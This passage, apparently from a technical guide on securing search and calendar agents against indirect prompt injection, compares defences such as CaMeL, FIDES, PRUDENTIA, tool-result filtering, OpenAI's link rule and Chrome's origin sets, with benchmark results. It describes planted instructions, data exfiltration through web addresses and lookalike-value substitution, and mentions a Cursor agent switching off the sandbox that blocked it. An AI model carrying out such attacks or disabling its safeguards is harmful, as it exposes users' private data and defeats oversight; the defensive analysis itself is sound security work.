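The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a check that misjudges an unusual request will probably misjudge several of the calls made for it. The same 2 per cent error rate could interrupt as few as 2 per cent of tasks, if the check blocked every call in a few tasks and none in the rest, or as many as 30 per cent, if no task had more than one false alarm. Developers should therefore measure the share of tasks interrupted as well as the error rate per call.

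The published measurements are in the same range as the calculation. In *AgentSentry*'s test, Task Shield wrongly intervened in 22.68 per cent of tasks and AttriGuard in 25.77 per cent. Those figures would correspond to errors on just under 2 per cent of calls if the tasks averaged 15 calls, or between 5 and 6 per cent if they averaged five.

Nearly all the alarms that a check raises on an ordinary web-search agent would be false. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about eight pages in a million. At that rate, an agent that reads 20 pages per task would encounter one about once every 6,000 tasks. Over the same 6,000 tasks, a check that interrupts 26 per cent of tasks would raise more than 1,500 false alarms. The comparison is rough, because search results aren't a random sample of the web and an attacker can send an invitation straight to a chosen person. Still, a developer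 can't treat each blocked call as evidence of an attack.

An agent can still complete a task after Task Shield interrupts it, because Task Shield's feedback lets the agent try another way. In the AgentSentry test, Task Shield interrupted more than a fifth of the tasks, but utility fell by only about 7 percentage points. Interruptions still take time and model calls. The AttriGuard paper suggests asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it, which shifts the burden to the user.

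The most effective way to reduce false alarms is to send fewer calls to a model. If ordinary software can check 12 of the 15 calls against the request record without error, a model need judge only three. At the same 2 per cent error rate per call, false alarms would then interrupt about 6 per cent of tasks.

Retries need a limit too. An agent following planted instructions gets the same feedback as one that made an honest mistake, and it may look for another way to carry out the refused action. The agent in Cursor did something similar when it switched off the sandbox that had blocked its command. Software outside the model should count the refusals in each task and, as in Chrome, return control to the user if the refusals continue.

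## Limiting what outside text can contribute to an action

An alignment check can establish that the user wanted an event on Thursday morning. It is much less able to assess the time, address, link or guest list, which the agent may have taken from a stranger's page. The designs described here control those details directly by restricting what can pass from outside text into a tool call. Most of them also record each value's provenance (where it came from), so that ordinary software can check whether a value from that source is allowed in a particular field.

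### A planner that never reads the page

Simon Willison proposed the dual-model pattern in 2023, and most later designs build on it. As *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes it, one model, the planner, holds the tools but never sees outside text. A second model, the reader, sees the outside text but has no tools and can only answer questions. (Researchers usually call it the quarantined model.) Ordinary software carries values between the two. For request A, the steps might be:

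1. The planner has seen only the user's request. It asks for a search and then for a clinic's page.
2. The software fetches the page and stores the text in a variable, which is a named slot. The planner learns the variable's name but not its contents.
3. The planner asks the reader to find the street address in that variable.
4. The reader answers, and the software stores the answer in a second variable, again without showing it to the planner.
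5. The planner asks for an event whose location is the second variable. The software fills in the actual address just before it creates the event.

If the page contains an instruction to share the calendar, the reader model may try to follow it but has no tool for sharing anything, and the planner model, which has that tool, never receives the instruction. The protection therefore doesn't depend on either model recognising an attack.

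The pattern stops planted tool calls but not planted content inside a value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which the planner asks the reader to draft a reply to an attacker's email, using that email and Alice's private notes. A reader that follows instructions in the email can copy the notes into the reply, which the planner then sends as intended. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the reader one source at a time. For example, the reader doesn't need the user's calendar to find a clinic's address.

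The planner also has to work without seeing most of its material. Like Chrome's critic, it is at a disadvantage when the right time depends on the clinic's opening hours, so some information about the page has to reach the planner or the software acting for it. *Twin Agent* (2026) compares several kinds of role separation and finds that it is hard to pass enough information through a restricted channel. As a result, agents complete fewer tasks or developers have to build a workflow for each kind of task.

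### Passing on only the values the agent needs

A simpler design keeps a single agent and filters what its tools return. Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) observe in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* that tools often return more than the agent needs. To send an email, an agent needs only an address, but looking up the contact may also return a description and comments, where an attacker can plant text.

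Before each tool call, a model specifies the expected data, its format, and its limits, such as an age between 0 and 120. After the call, a model extracts only the data that fits, and the agent receives the extract instead of the full result. For request A, the extract from a clinic's page might be an address and two times, which would leave out an instruction to share the calendar because it fits neither format.

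This doesn't work when the agent needs a long passage, for instance to summarise an email. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second module, which passes the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If the model does, the module either rejects the text or has a model remove the part that triggered the call.

They tested the combination on AgentDojo, the test set used for several figures in earlier sections. The table gives results without the defence, then with it. The attack success rates are for the strongest of three attacks.

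| Model | Attack success rate | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% → 0.5% | 61.9% → 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% → 0% | 49.5% → 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 45.4% |

The defence stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent running on Qwen3-32B failed almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The second module caused much of that loss by misclassifying ordinary data as a trigger and removing it. With extraction alone, Qwen3-32B completed 63.9 per cent of tasks, and the three attacks succeeded about 1 per cent of the time on average. Extraction alone looks like the better choice for a search and calendar agent that mostly needs short facts.

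The method isn't guaranteed to work, because a model extracts the data and may not keep to the format. A developer can tighten it by having ordinary software check the format, for example by rejecting anything that isn't a valid time. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still supply a false value in the right format. For example, a user asks the agent to send a payment to "Doctor John", and the lookup returns an attacker's email address under that name. The address passes the format check, and the agent calls only the tools the user expected.

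### CaMeL: the request as a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any outside text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance tracking, describes this as isolating control flow from data flow. Control flow is which steps run and in what order, and data flow is the values that pass between them. In plain words, a program for request A could be:

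1. Search for dentists near the office and open the first clinic's page.
2. Ask the reader for the opening hours and the address.
3. Get Thursday's free slots from the calendar.
4. Choose the first half-hour between 8:00 and 12:00 that is both free and within the opening hours.
5. Create an event at that time, with that address and no guests.

An interpreter, which is software that runs the program line by line, tags each value with its origin. The tags follow the values through the program, so the time chosen in step 4 carries the tags of both the clinic's page and the calendar. Before each tool call, the software applies rules to the arguments' tags. The interpreter sets the tags, not a model, so a claim on a page that it is trustworthy has no effect on its tags.

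Outside text cannot add a step, because the planner finishes writing the program before any outside text arrives. This also means the planner can't revise the program later. It can include branches, such as trying a second clinic if the first is closed on Thursdays, but it must write them in advance.

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report that agents complete up to 30 per cent fewer tasks on AgentDojo when protected by systems such as CaMeL and FIDES. The loss can be far greater for agents that work by viewing a screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. Its planner writes the whole plan before anything happens on the screen and never sees the output of the model that reads the screen.

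*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) compares this adaptation of CaMeL with the authors' own system. No attack on the adaptation succeeded, but it completed only 8.3 per cent of 36 ordinary desktop tasks, compared with 58.3 per cent for an unprotected agent. It used a fifth as many tokens as the unprotected agent, although its successes were concentrated in a few kinds of task. These results come from the developers of a competing system, and computer screens are an especially hard setting because trusted and untrusted content appear side by side. A calendar tool suits CaMeL's approach much better because it has separate fields for the time, place and guests.

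### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that lets the planner choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

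When a value z depends on x and y, the software combines their labels:

- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted.
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), so only people who may read both x and y may read z.

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything in the prompt. This is cautious, but finer tracking is difficult. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) notes that a model may rewrite or summarise outside text, or use it to choose a later action, which leaves no copied words to trace. Its system, NeuroTaint, reconstructs such influence from the log after a run. That could help a developer find out how a wrong address got into a calendar event, but it can't stop the event from being created.

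Under this cautious rule, a single web page would make the planner's whole context untrusted. FIDES prevents this by hiding data in a variable when the data's label is more restrictive than the current context's. The planner can then pass the variable to a tool without reading it, ask a reader a question about it, or open it. Opening it adds the data to the planner's context and combines the data's label with the context's. The rules may then forbid some actions.

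The planner can also limit the reader's answer to a fixed type. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, a choice from a list of n options carries log₂ n bits, and free text has no such limit. Request A has eight possible starting times, every half hour from 8:00 to 11:30, so the choice carries three bits. A page could influence which time the agent picks, but three bits aren't enough to convey an instruction.

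Costa and colleagues suggest that a developer may accept such small answers as a basis for action. In their example, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. A reader first returns one bit indicating whether there is a proposal, and the planner reads that bit. A reader then extracts the details into a variable, and the planner passes the variable to the calendar tool without reading its contents.

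Seip and colleagues object that one bit can be enough to send an agent down a harmful branch. They are right, but how much harm an attacker can do depends on what the branches do. If the agent is choosing between creating a private event and doing nothing, an attacker who controls the bit can cause only a nuisance. Limiting the answer to one bit gives little protection when one branch sends the user's files to someone.

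FIDES then applies two kinds of rule to the labels. The agent may take an action with consequences only if the decision to take it came from a trusted context, and it may send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read it. A developer can also set a different rule for each argument, for example by requiring a trusted recipient for a message but allowing its text to come from a web search.

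The formal guarantee, called explicit secrecy, covers direct flows of private data to places an outsider can see, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of steps. If the agent opens a clinic's page only after finding that the user is free at 9:30, the clinic can learn something about the user's calendar from the visit. The guarantee also holds only if the developer has labelled the data correctly and written suitable rules.

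On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent without rules. With rules, none did by the researchers' count. AgentDojo's own scoring still recorded three successes against FIDES, which they inspected and ruled out. The effect on ordinary tasks, with GPT-4o as the model, was substantial:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
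| Basic, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. Compared with the unprotected agent, the completion rate falls from 84 to 50 per cent, taking a simple average of the four columns. Some of this loss is intentional, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, and an attacker can exploit that kind of delegated request. GPT-4o also confused the variables in some tasks. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

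Each question to the reader adds a turn, which takes more time and tokens. The researchers had not tried to make FIDES efficient, and it sent the reader only one question at a time.

### A planner that knows the rules

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them also at Microsoft, built a successor to FIDES called PRUDENTIA. The planner in FIDES isn't given the rules, so it may break one unnecessarily, for example by opening a variable it could have passed on unread. PRUDENTIA gives the planner the rule for each tool and requires it to justify opening a variable. Enforcement is the same as in FIDES, so a planner that misapplies the rules may fail to complete a task but can't execute a forbidden call.

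They also propose measuring usefulness by how much an agent can do without asking its user to approve an action. With the model o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with no approvals, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an agent that asks before every action with consequences. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES over the whole test set (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 against 75.7 per cent).

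They argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to label-based systems. Those comparisons allowed the protected agent no user approvals, while the unprotected agent acted as though the user had approved everything. This is a good argument for a developer who would otherwise ask the user to approve every calendar change, but it matters less to one who wouldn't ask for approval at all.

PRUDENTIA needs fewer approvals partly because it lets the user vouch for a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. In the researchers' example, the user endorses an email containing a ten-item to-do list, and the agent carries out all ten items after one question instead of ten. If a stranger added one of the items, however, the user's endorsement authorises that item too. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would say yes, so their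 figures don't show how often people would vouch for the wrong email.

### Request A with a label on every value

Provenance rules turn the request record's list of permitted arguments into something that software can enforce. The record says that outside text may supply an address, and the labels show whether a particular address came from there. For the event in request A, a developer could use these rules:

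| Argument | May it come from the dentist's page? | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Date | No, only from the user's request and the program's clock | It is the Thursday the user meant |
| Start time | Partly: the page supplies opening hours and the calendar supplies free slots | It is one of the eight permitted starts and the user is free |
| Title | Only the clinic's name | It is short, plain text |
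| Location | Yes | It has the form of a street address |
| Notes | Yes | They contain nothing that depends on the calendar |
| Link | No | The field is empty |
| Guests | No | The list is empty |
| Who can see the event | No | Only the user |

The start time depends on both the page and the calendar, so its labels are "untrusted" and "only the user may read it". The software can put the time in an event that nobody else sees, but can't put it in a web address or a message. Booking the slot would reveal the time to the clinic, which is another reason to treat booking as a new request that needs the user's agreement.

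The same labels would stop the agent from opening a page whose address contains calendar entries, because the site's owner is not among the permitted readers. The labels stay on the entries even when the model paraphrases them, so this check can catch entries that a word-by-word comparison of the address with the calendar could miss.

A confidentiality rule could also have stopped Miggo's attack on Gemini by keeping the summary of private meetings out of an event the attacker could open. But the software can apply that rule only if it knows who can see a new event, so a developer has to check how the user's calendar is shared rather than assume new events are private.

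### A false value in a permitted field

These rules would also accept the rival clinic's address, since it has the right format and they allow the location to come from an untrusted source. That wouldn't violate any guarantee, because none covers whether a permitted value is true.

A developer could require the location to be trusted, but then the agent could hardly ever add an address that the user didn't already have. Using the reader doesn't guarantee a correct address either. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that outside text can manipulate the reader's answers, so a planted instruction could make it report the wrong address even when the correct one is on the page.

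Seip and colleagues wrote 78 tasks to test this weakness. In each, the attacker replaced a value the agent needed with another of the same type, such as a colleague's email address with a lookalike. The attack worked on an unprotected agent using Qwen3.8-27B in at least one of three runs for 43.6 per cent of the tasks. It worked for 38.5 per cent in a single run with GPT-5.6-Luna.

They also ran ten difficult attacks of various kinds on two of Anthropic's models with the company's default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten. Claude Sonnet 5 failed twice, both times by sending a sales report to an impersonator whose address resembled the colleague's. Ten attacks are too few to estimate a failure rate reliably, but a current commercial model can still make this mistake.

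### How search agents handle unreliable pages

Search results can contain false details even when no one is attacking the agent. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sampled 8,933 highly ranked search results and found that 4.3 per cent came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. If such results were spread evenly, about one search in five would return at least one among its first five results (1 − 0.957⁵ ≈ 0.20). In a separate test of 1,000 health questions, giving a small model access to search changed its yes-or-no answer 46 times, often towards accepting a risky or unproven treatment.

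Their main experiment has 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, planted instructions and misinformation. In each case the user asks an ordinary question, and the researchers add one unreliable, model-written page to the genuine search results. A model then checks whether the agent's answer shows the intended harm. Human reviewers agreed with it more than 95 per cent of the time.

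The tests covered 17 models and three agent designs. In the simplest design, the software searches for the user's exact words and gives the results to the model. In the second, the model can call the search tool up to three times. The third is a deep-research agent, which splits the question into parts, searches, reviews what it has found and may search again.

| Result | Search results supplied | Model calls the search tool | Deep research |
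|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, all risks | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Average of the 17 models, all risks | 63.1% | 49.3% | – |

The safest combination was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the search tool, at 4.6 per cent. The models date from 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to the models a developer would choose now, but the differences between risks are more likely to last. With search results supplied, misinformation succeeded in 72.9 per cent of cases on average and planted instructions in 55.3 per cent. GPT-5 with the search tool never followed a planted instruction but was still vulnerable to other risks.

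Users may not notice the harm. With the search tool, a judging model rated the answers slightly more helpful when the results included the unreliable page (92.2 out of 100) than when they didn't (91.4).

Dong and colleagues point out that the rates don't measure how often deployed agents go wrong. Every case contains a bad page, and the researchers kept only cases that had already fooled a small model. But they used just one bad page per case and didn't tell the model that wrote it to make it persuasive.

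A warning in the prompt that some sites may be unreliable made little difference. Screening the results with a separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, cut the attack success rate by roughly half, although it caught only 44.2 per cent of the bad pages. GPT-4.1-mini could often identify a bad page when that was its only task, but it tended to rely on the same kind of page when answering a question. A developer should therefore make checking a separate step.

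Forcing the agent to search more also lowered the attack's success rate. With GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell from 49.9 per cent when the software required three searches to 36.7 per cent when it required nine. When the model could decide when to stop, raising its limit from three searches to nine left the rate at about 74 per cent. The test with forced searches probably overstates the benefit, because the bad page appeared only in the first search and all later results were genuine. An attacker with several sites could appear in more than one search.

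### Corroborating a detail before acting on it

SA-CUA, Seip and colleagues' system, checks a detail in an order that other agents could copy. First, a component that hasn't seen the proposed value works out from trusted sources what the value should be. Ordinary software then compares the two values, allowing for differences in format. An attacker can make the comparison fail but can't choose which value passes.

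Asking another model whether the proposed value looks right is a weaker check than a fresh lookup, because an attacker can word the value to persuade that model. The fresh lookup has to start from something the suspect page didn't supply. If the agent follows that page's link to a clinic's "official site", the attacker may control both the page and the site.

For search and calendar agents, three sources are the most practical:

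- **The user's own contacts.** These are the best check on a guest or a message's recipient, and would have exposed the impersonator's address in the Sonnet 5 test. They cover only people and businesses the user already knows. Entries that the agent or an incoming invitation added shouldn't count, or a stranger could supply both the value and its confirmation.
- **The official site.** This suits details such as a clinic's hours and address. To find the site, the agent can use an address the user has saved or a public register of dentists. It should rely only on text that the clinic controls, because a page may also carry reviews. SA-CUA draws a similar line by treating as untrusted any part of a page that someone other than the site's operator can change.
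- **A second independent source.** This can help with almost any fact, but two directories that copied the same entry count as one source. Agreement is more convincing if the sources have different owners and collect their information separately.

With these kinds of checks, none of the 78 value-substitution attacks succeeded against SA-CUA. The agent completed 50.9 per cent of the attacked tasks with Qwen3.8-27B and 69.2 per cent with GPT-5.6-Luna, compared with 53.4 and 60.3 per cent without protection. On 99 web tasks without attacks, however, SA-CUA completed only about half, while the unprotected agent completed about nine in ten. SA-CUA also used 4.2 times as many tokens, even when the model provider could reuse the unchanging part of the prompt.

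Much of that loss came from details that no trusted source could confirm. If a user asks for a laptop that meets some condition, the seller's listing is often the only source of that information. A strict rule then blocks the purchase even if the listing is accurate.

A calendar agent doesn't need to be equally strict about every field, because some wrong values do more harm than others. A wrong guest may receive private information, so the agent should add a guest only if the email address matches the user's request or contacts. A wrong clinic address can waste the user's morning, but the user can correct it beforehand. If the agent can't confirm the clinic's address, it can still create the event, mark the address as unconfirmed and name the page it came from. It should also tell the user in its reply that the address is unconfirmed, since few people read the notes on an appointment before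 setting out.

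## Fixed limits on links, sites and calendar changes

No check described so far catches every planted instruction or false detail, so a developer also needs to restrict what a misled agent can do. A fixed limit is a rule that ordinary software enforces on every tool call, whatever the model has read or concluded.

Suppose a web page has convinced an agent that it must register the user's calendar with a compliance system. The software that runs the agent's tool calls checks a few fields, such as the web address or the guest list, and refuses a call if any of them breaks a rule. It doesn't check the page's reasoning, so a more persuasive page is no more likely to get past this check. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* gives a similar reason for keeping Gemini's rules on outgoing links outside the model, which is that no detector catches every injection.

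A fixed limit holds only if the agent can't switch it off. The agent in Cursor, for example, switched off its sandbox. The limit must also depend on facts that a stranger can't supply, such as the user's own words. Every fixed limit blocks some legitimate tasks, because the software applies it without considering what the user wants.

### What a web address can carry

The Augsburg and Silent Egress attacks both sent data out through a web address. An address can contain extra text besides the site and page, such as the words someone typed into a search form. The site receives the whole address and commonly logs it. If a planted instruction leads an agent working on request A to add the user's other Thursday appointments to the address of a clinic's page, whoever runs the site can read them.

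The user may see no sign of this. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that the request can happen in the background, when a program loads an image or previews a link.

A list of trusted sites worked in the Silent Egress test, where the attacker's server was clearly not on it, but OpenAI gives two reasons why such a list isn't enough for a general assistant. First, many reputable sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so software that checks only the first site can let a request through to an attacker. Second, a strict list blocks too much. A neighbourhood dentist is unlikely to be on one, and if the agent shows warnings for every small business, users learn to click through them without reading.

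### OpenAI's rule for links

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation:

1. A crawler, which is a program that explores the public web, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it.
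4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The agent opens the link only if the user chooses to go ahead.

The rule works because an address that became public independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. The records would probably include the clinic's page of opening hours, but they would not include the same address with the user's appointments added, so the agent couldn't load that version unnoticed. Redirects also pose less risk, because a public address normally contains no private data to pass on.

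Exact matching can block legitimate pages that a scheduling agent needs. A clinic's booking page may put the chosen date in its URL, and the crawler may never have recorded the URL with that date. New pages and personal links, such as one for changing an existing appointment, will also fail to match. OpenAI doesn't report how often the rule blocks a legitimate page.

The guarantee covers only user-specific data that would leak quietly through the address when the agent fetches something. OpenAI states that it doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy, that a site won't try to manipulate the user, that a page contains no misleading or harmful instructions, or that browsing is safe in every other sense. The rule also doesn't apply to data that leaves by another route, such as an email or, as in Miggo's attack, a calendar event.

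A security researcher reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. According to his Embrace The Red post, *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, OpenAI added a first check, called url_safe, in December 2023 and strengthened it around August 2025. For a time, its macOS and iOS apps lacked the check. The researcher calls the present rule a significant improvement but warns that it protects only products whose developers use it. Small leaks also remain possible, because an agent's choice of which public pages to open can reveal information. He suggests making these leaks harder by storing each page for a few minutes or by not letting the agent visit the same address twice in a session.

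He also understands that ChatGPT treats an address in the user's own message as safe for that conversation. This exception is sensible because the agent didn't write the address and can't have added anything to it.

A developer who has no crawler can approximate the rule by letting the agent open an address only if it matches, character for character, one that the user typed or the search engine returned. Links copied exactly from a page the agent has already opened are a reasonable addition, because the page's author couldn't have put the user's appointments in a link without already knowing them. The agent may follow the clinic's link to its opening hours but can't add anything to the address. It also can't fill in a search form on the clinic's site, so this limit would obstruct a request to check which dentists there have evening appointments.

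Google uses a similar rule in Chrome. According to Parker, a fixed check restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

### Which sites the agent may read and write to

A rule about addresses doesn't control what an agent does after reaching a page. Browsers have long limited what ordinary web pages can do through the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one origin (roughly, a website) from reading or changing content from another. If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and a malicious site in another, the malicious site can't read the bank balance.

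An agent built into the browser can undo the protection of the same-origin policy, because it may be able to read pages from different sites and type into any of them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, observe that the policy is then only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

Chrome's answer is a design called Agent Origin Sets. For each task, the browser keeps two lists:

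- Read-only origins are sites whose content the model may receive.
- Read-writable origins are sites where the agent may also click and type.

The agent may send data from the sites it reads only to sites on the writable list. If a page embeds content, such as an advertisement, from a site on neither the readable nor the writable list, the browser doesn't show that content to the model.

For request A, a clinic's site and a directory of dentists would be read-only, and the user's web calendar would be writable. The agent could copy the clinic's address into the calendar but couldn't type the user's appointments into the clinic's contact form. The user's webmail would be on neither list. If the user later asked the agent to book the slot, the clinic's site would have to become writable, and the lists would no longer prevent the agent from sending calendar entries to it.

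The two lists still need the rule on model-written addresses, or an agent could use an address to send data to a site where it isn't allowed to type.

A gating function decides which sites belong on the lists. The planning model can propose a site, but the gating function must approve it. Like Chrome's User Alignment Critic, the gating function receives no untrusted web content, so text on a page can't directly influence its decisions. Before the agent opens a site that isn't yet readable, a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task. It also reviews cases in which a page redirects the browser to a new site without any action by the agent.

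Agent Origin Sets are therefore only partly a fixed limit, because ordinary browser code enforces the lists but a model helps decide what goes on them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome determines relevance, or how well that decision withstands malicious input. An attacker whose clinic site appears in the search results for request A doesn't need to defeat the gating function, since the site really is relevant to finding a dentist.

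The code published by Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, combines fixed rules with judgement. The browser lets the agent move between pages of the same site. Before a move to a different site, it checks a fixed block list and a fixed list of permitted sites, and the block list takes priority. A site on neither list needs a further check. The browser keeps a set of approved sites for the task and can add a new one when the model or the user confirms it. For sensitive sites, the user must give the confirmation.

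### How much of the design Chrome uses

Chrome's first version was simpler than the design. Parker wrote in December 2025 that it tracked only the read-writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them. A limit on writing restricts where a misled agent can act, but it doesn't reduce how much outside text or private data the agent reads.

Tests by Roesner and Kohlbrenner in late January and early February 2026 are consistent with that description. When they asked Chrome with Gemini about a page, it also read content that the page had embedded from another origin. It read other tabs only with the user's permission. They didn't find a working prompt injection for Chrome, so their tests showed that one condition for a theft between sites was present, but didn't show that the theft would succeed.

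Public information since then doesn't settle whether the read-only list is in use. Chromium code online in June 2026 attaches newly added writable sites to each task, which fits the simpler version. However, a list of readable sites could exist elsewhere in the browser. In August 2026 Berschadski described the agent as limited to sites strictly relevant to its task, without distinguishing reading from writing. A company assessing Chrome's agent should assume it may read anything on a page it opens, unless Google confirms otherwise.

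Other browsers varied widely in how much of a page they gave their assistants. Of the seven that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested, Firefox gave the least. When the user clicked a button to summarise a page, Firefox sent the model the main page's text but no embedded content. ChatGPT Atlas without its agent mode also ignored embedded content in the main tests, but had sometimes included it in earlier ones. The researchers suspect that the browser still supplied the content and the model didn't use it.

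A trained refusal and a fixed limit can look the same to an outsider running a short test. The surest way to tell them apart is to ask the vendor which component enforces the restriction, or to inspect the data the model receives. Roesner and Kohlbrenner want browsers to isolate agents by origin, so that no single agent handles content from both the bank and the malicious site. They recommend that users avoid agentic browsers until the designs improve.

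### From hazards to rules for a calendar agent

A calendar has no equivalent of the same-origin policy, so the developer has to work out which rules it needs. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* for an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts, with tools to list events, update an event and send an email.

In their example, which involves no attacker, a user adds an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent emails colleagues about the change, accidentally revealing the reason. Each tool works correctly, but combining them causes the harm.

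To find such hazards in advance, the researchers adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering that aviation also uses. It looks for dangerous interactions between parts of a system instead of faults in a single part. The developer lists the people the agent affects and what they value, then asks what they could lose and which behaviour would cause the loss. For the calendar agent, this produces two chains:

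| Step | Privacy | Timely notice |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | The user | Other people at the meeting |
| Possible loss | Private information reaches colleagues | They hear of a change too late |
| Behaviour that causes it | The agent puts private details in an email | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody |
| Requirement | Emails contain only essential event details unless the user authorises more | The agent promptly notifies every other attendee |
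| Enforceable rule | An email must exclude any data that is private to its recipient; event details are private to non-attendees, as is anything derived from them | An email to each attendee must directly follow every update |

The last step is necessary because software can't test whether a detail is "essential". It can test whether a recipient attends the event that a piece of data came from, as long as the data still has its label.

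Doshi and colleagues then sort the agent's sequences of actions into four groups. The software blocks some, such as putting private data into an email, and requires others, such as sending a notice after each update. It allows safe sequences without asking and asks the user about uncertain ones, for example whether an email may include a private detail. A component separate from the agent should intercept every tool call and apply these rules.

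Rules that are sensible separately can conflict. One cautious policy in the paper blocks all emails once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But the agent has to list the events to find the clash, so this policy would also block the notices that the other rule requires. A better solution is for the software to fill in a template with the meeting's title, new time and attendees from the calendar record, then send the notice itself, without any text from the model. Colleagues would then learn the new time but not why the meeting moved.

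A rule that requires an action, such as notifying attendees of a change, also makes some mistakes worse. If a planted instruction leads the agent to move a meeting with 40 attendees, the software sends 40 emails. Holding notices for a few minutes would give the user time to reverse the change, but it would also delay notices of genuine changes.

The researchers checked their rules in Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for sequences of steps that break a rule. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but none with them, within the lengths it searched. Useful sequences, such as creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants, remained possible. The researchers had not yet built the component that would intercept real calls, so this is evidence only about the logic of the rules. The result also depends on correct labels. For example, if the medical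 appointment is labelled "public", the rules will let its title through.

### A sample set of calendar rules

The same method gives a useful starting set for a general calendar agent. Each of these four rules would get in the way of a legitimate request:

| Rule | What the software enforces | A legitimate task it obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| No outside guests unless the user named them | It compares every guest with the user's own words and contacts | "Invite the four speakers listed on the conference page" |
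| New events are private by default | It sets the event's visibility itself and ignores the model's choice | "Add the planning day to the calendar", when the user expects colleagues to see it |
| No deletion without an undo record | It saves a complete copy of the event first | "Remove every trace of that appointment" |
| The agent can't read invitations from unknown senders until the user accepts them | It leaves them out of what the calendar and email tools return | "Accept the interview invitation that came this morning", from a new recruiter |

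The developer has to define "outside" and "named" for the rule on guests. An outsider could be anyone without a company address in a company calendar, and should be anyone but the user in a personal one. A guest counts as named if the user typed the guest's email address or a name that matches exactly one contact. The software should apply the same test when the agent edits an event that already has guests, because new text in the description may reach all of them. For the conference speakers, the agent can prepare the event without guests and let the user add the addresses.

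Making new events private by default would have countered Miggo's attack on Gemini if the setting hid the event from the attacker. A developer should test this with a second account, since people who can edit a calendar may still be able to see private events on it. The user can override the default by asking for a shared event, but text on a web page can't.

An undo record should include the guest list, the notes and any repeat pattern, and the software should save it where the agent can't write. The software should also save a record before changing an event, because overwriting a meeting's time and notes can lose as much as deleting it. Nassi and colleagues rated deletions as minor, which holds only if a copy exists and the user notices the loss. The software, not the model, should therefore add a list of deleted events to the agent's reply. An undo record can't recall a cancellation already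 sent to guests.

A calendar setting can provide part of the protection against unknown senders. Captain (2026), in *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk*, recommends Google Calendar's strictest option, which adds an invitation only after the user responds to it. Until then, neither the agent nor the user sees the invitation on the calendar, so the user may overlook it. A filter in the agent program can hide the invitation from the agent alone, but it has to cover the inbox too, or an agent that reads email will find the same text there.

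The user must accept the invitation outside the agent, for example by clicking a button in the calendar. If the agent could accept it, the rule would give no protection. Comet's user had asked the agent to accept a meeting, which this rule would not allow.

The rule also affects request B. If a new client has proposed a meeting on Tuesday, an agent that can't read the invitation may report that the user is free. The software can reduce this problem by marking the time as "unconfirmed" without showing the agent the title, description or sender's name. The agent then avoids a double booking, and the user knows there is an invitation to check.

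Accepting an invitation doesn't make its text trustworthy, and even a known sender can plant instructions in it. The other three rules must still apply after the agent has read the invitation.

### Permissions for one task at a time

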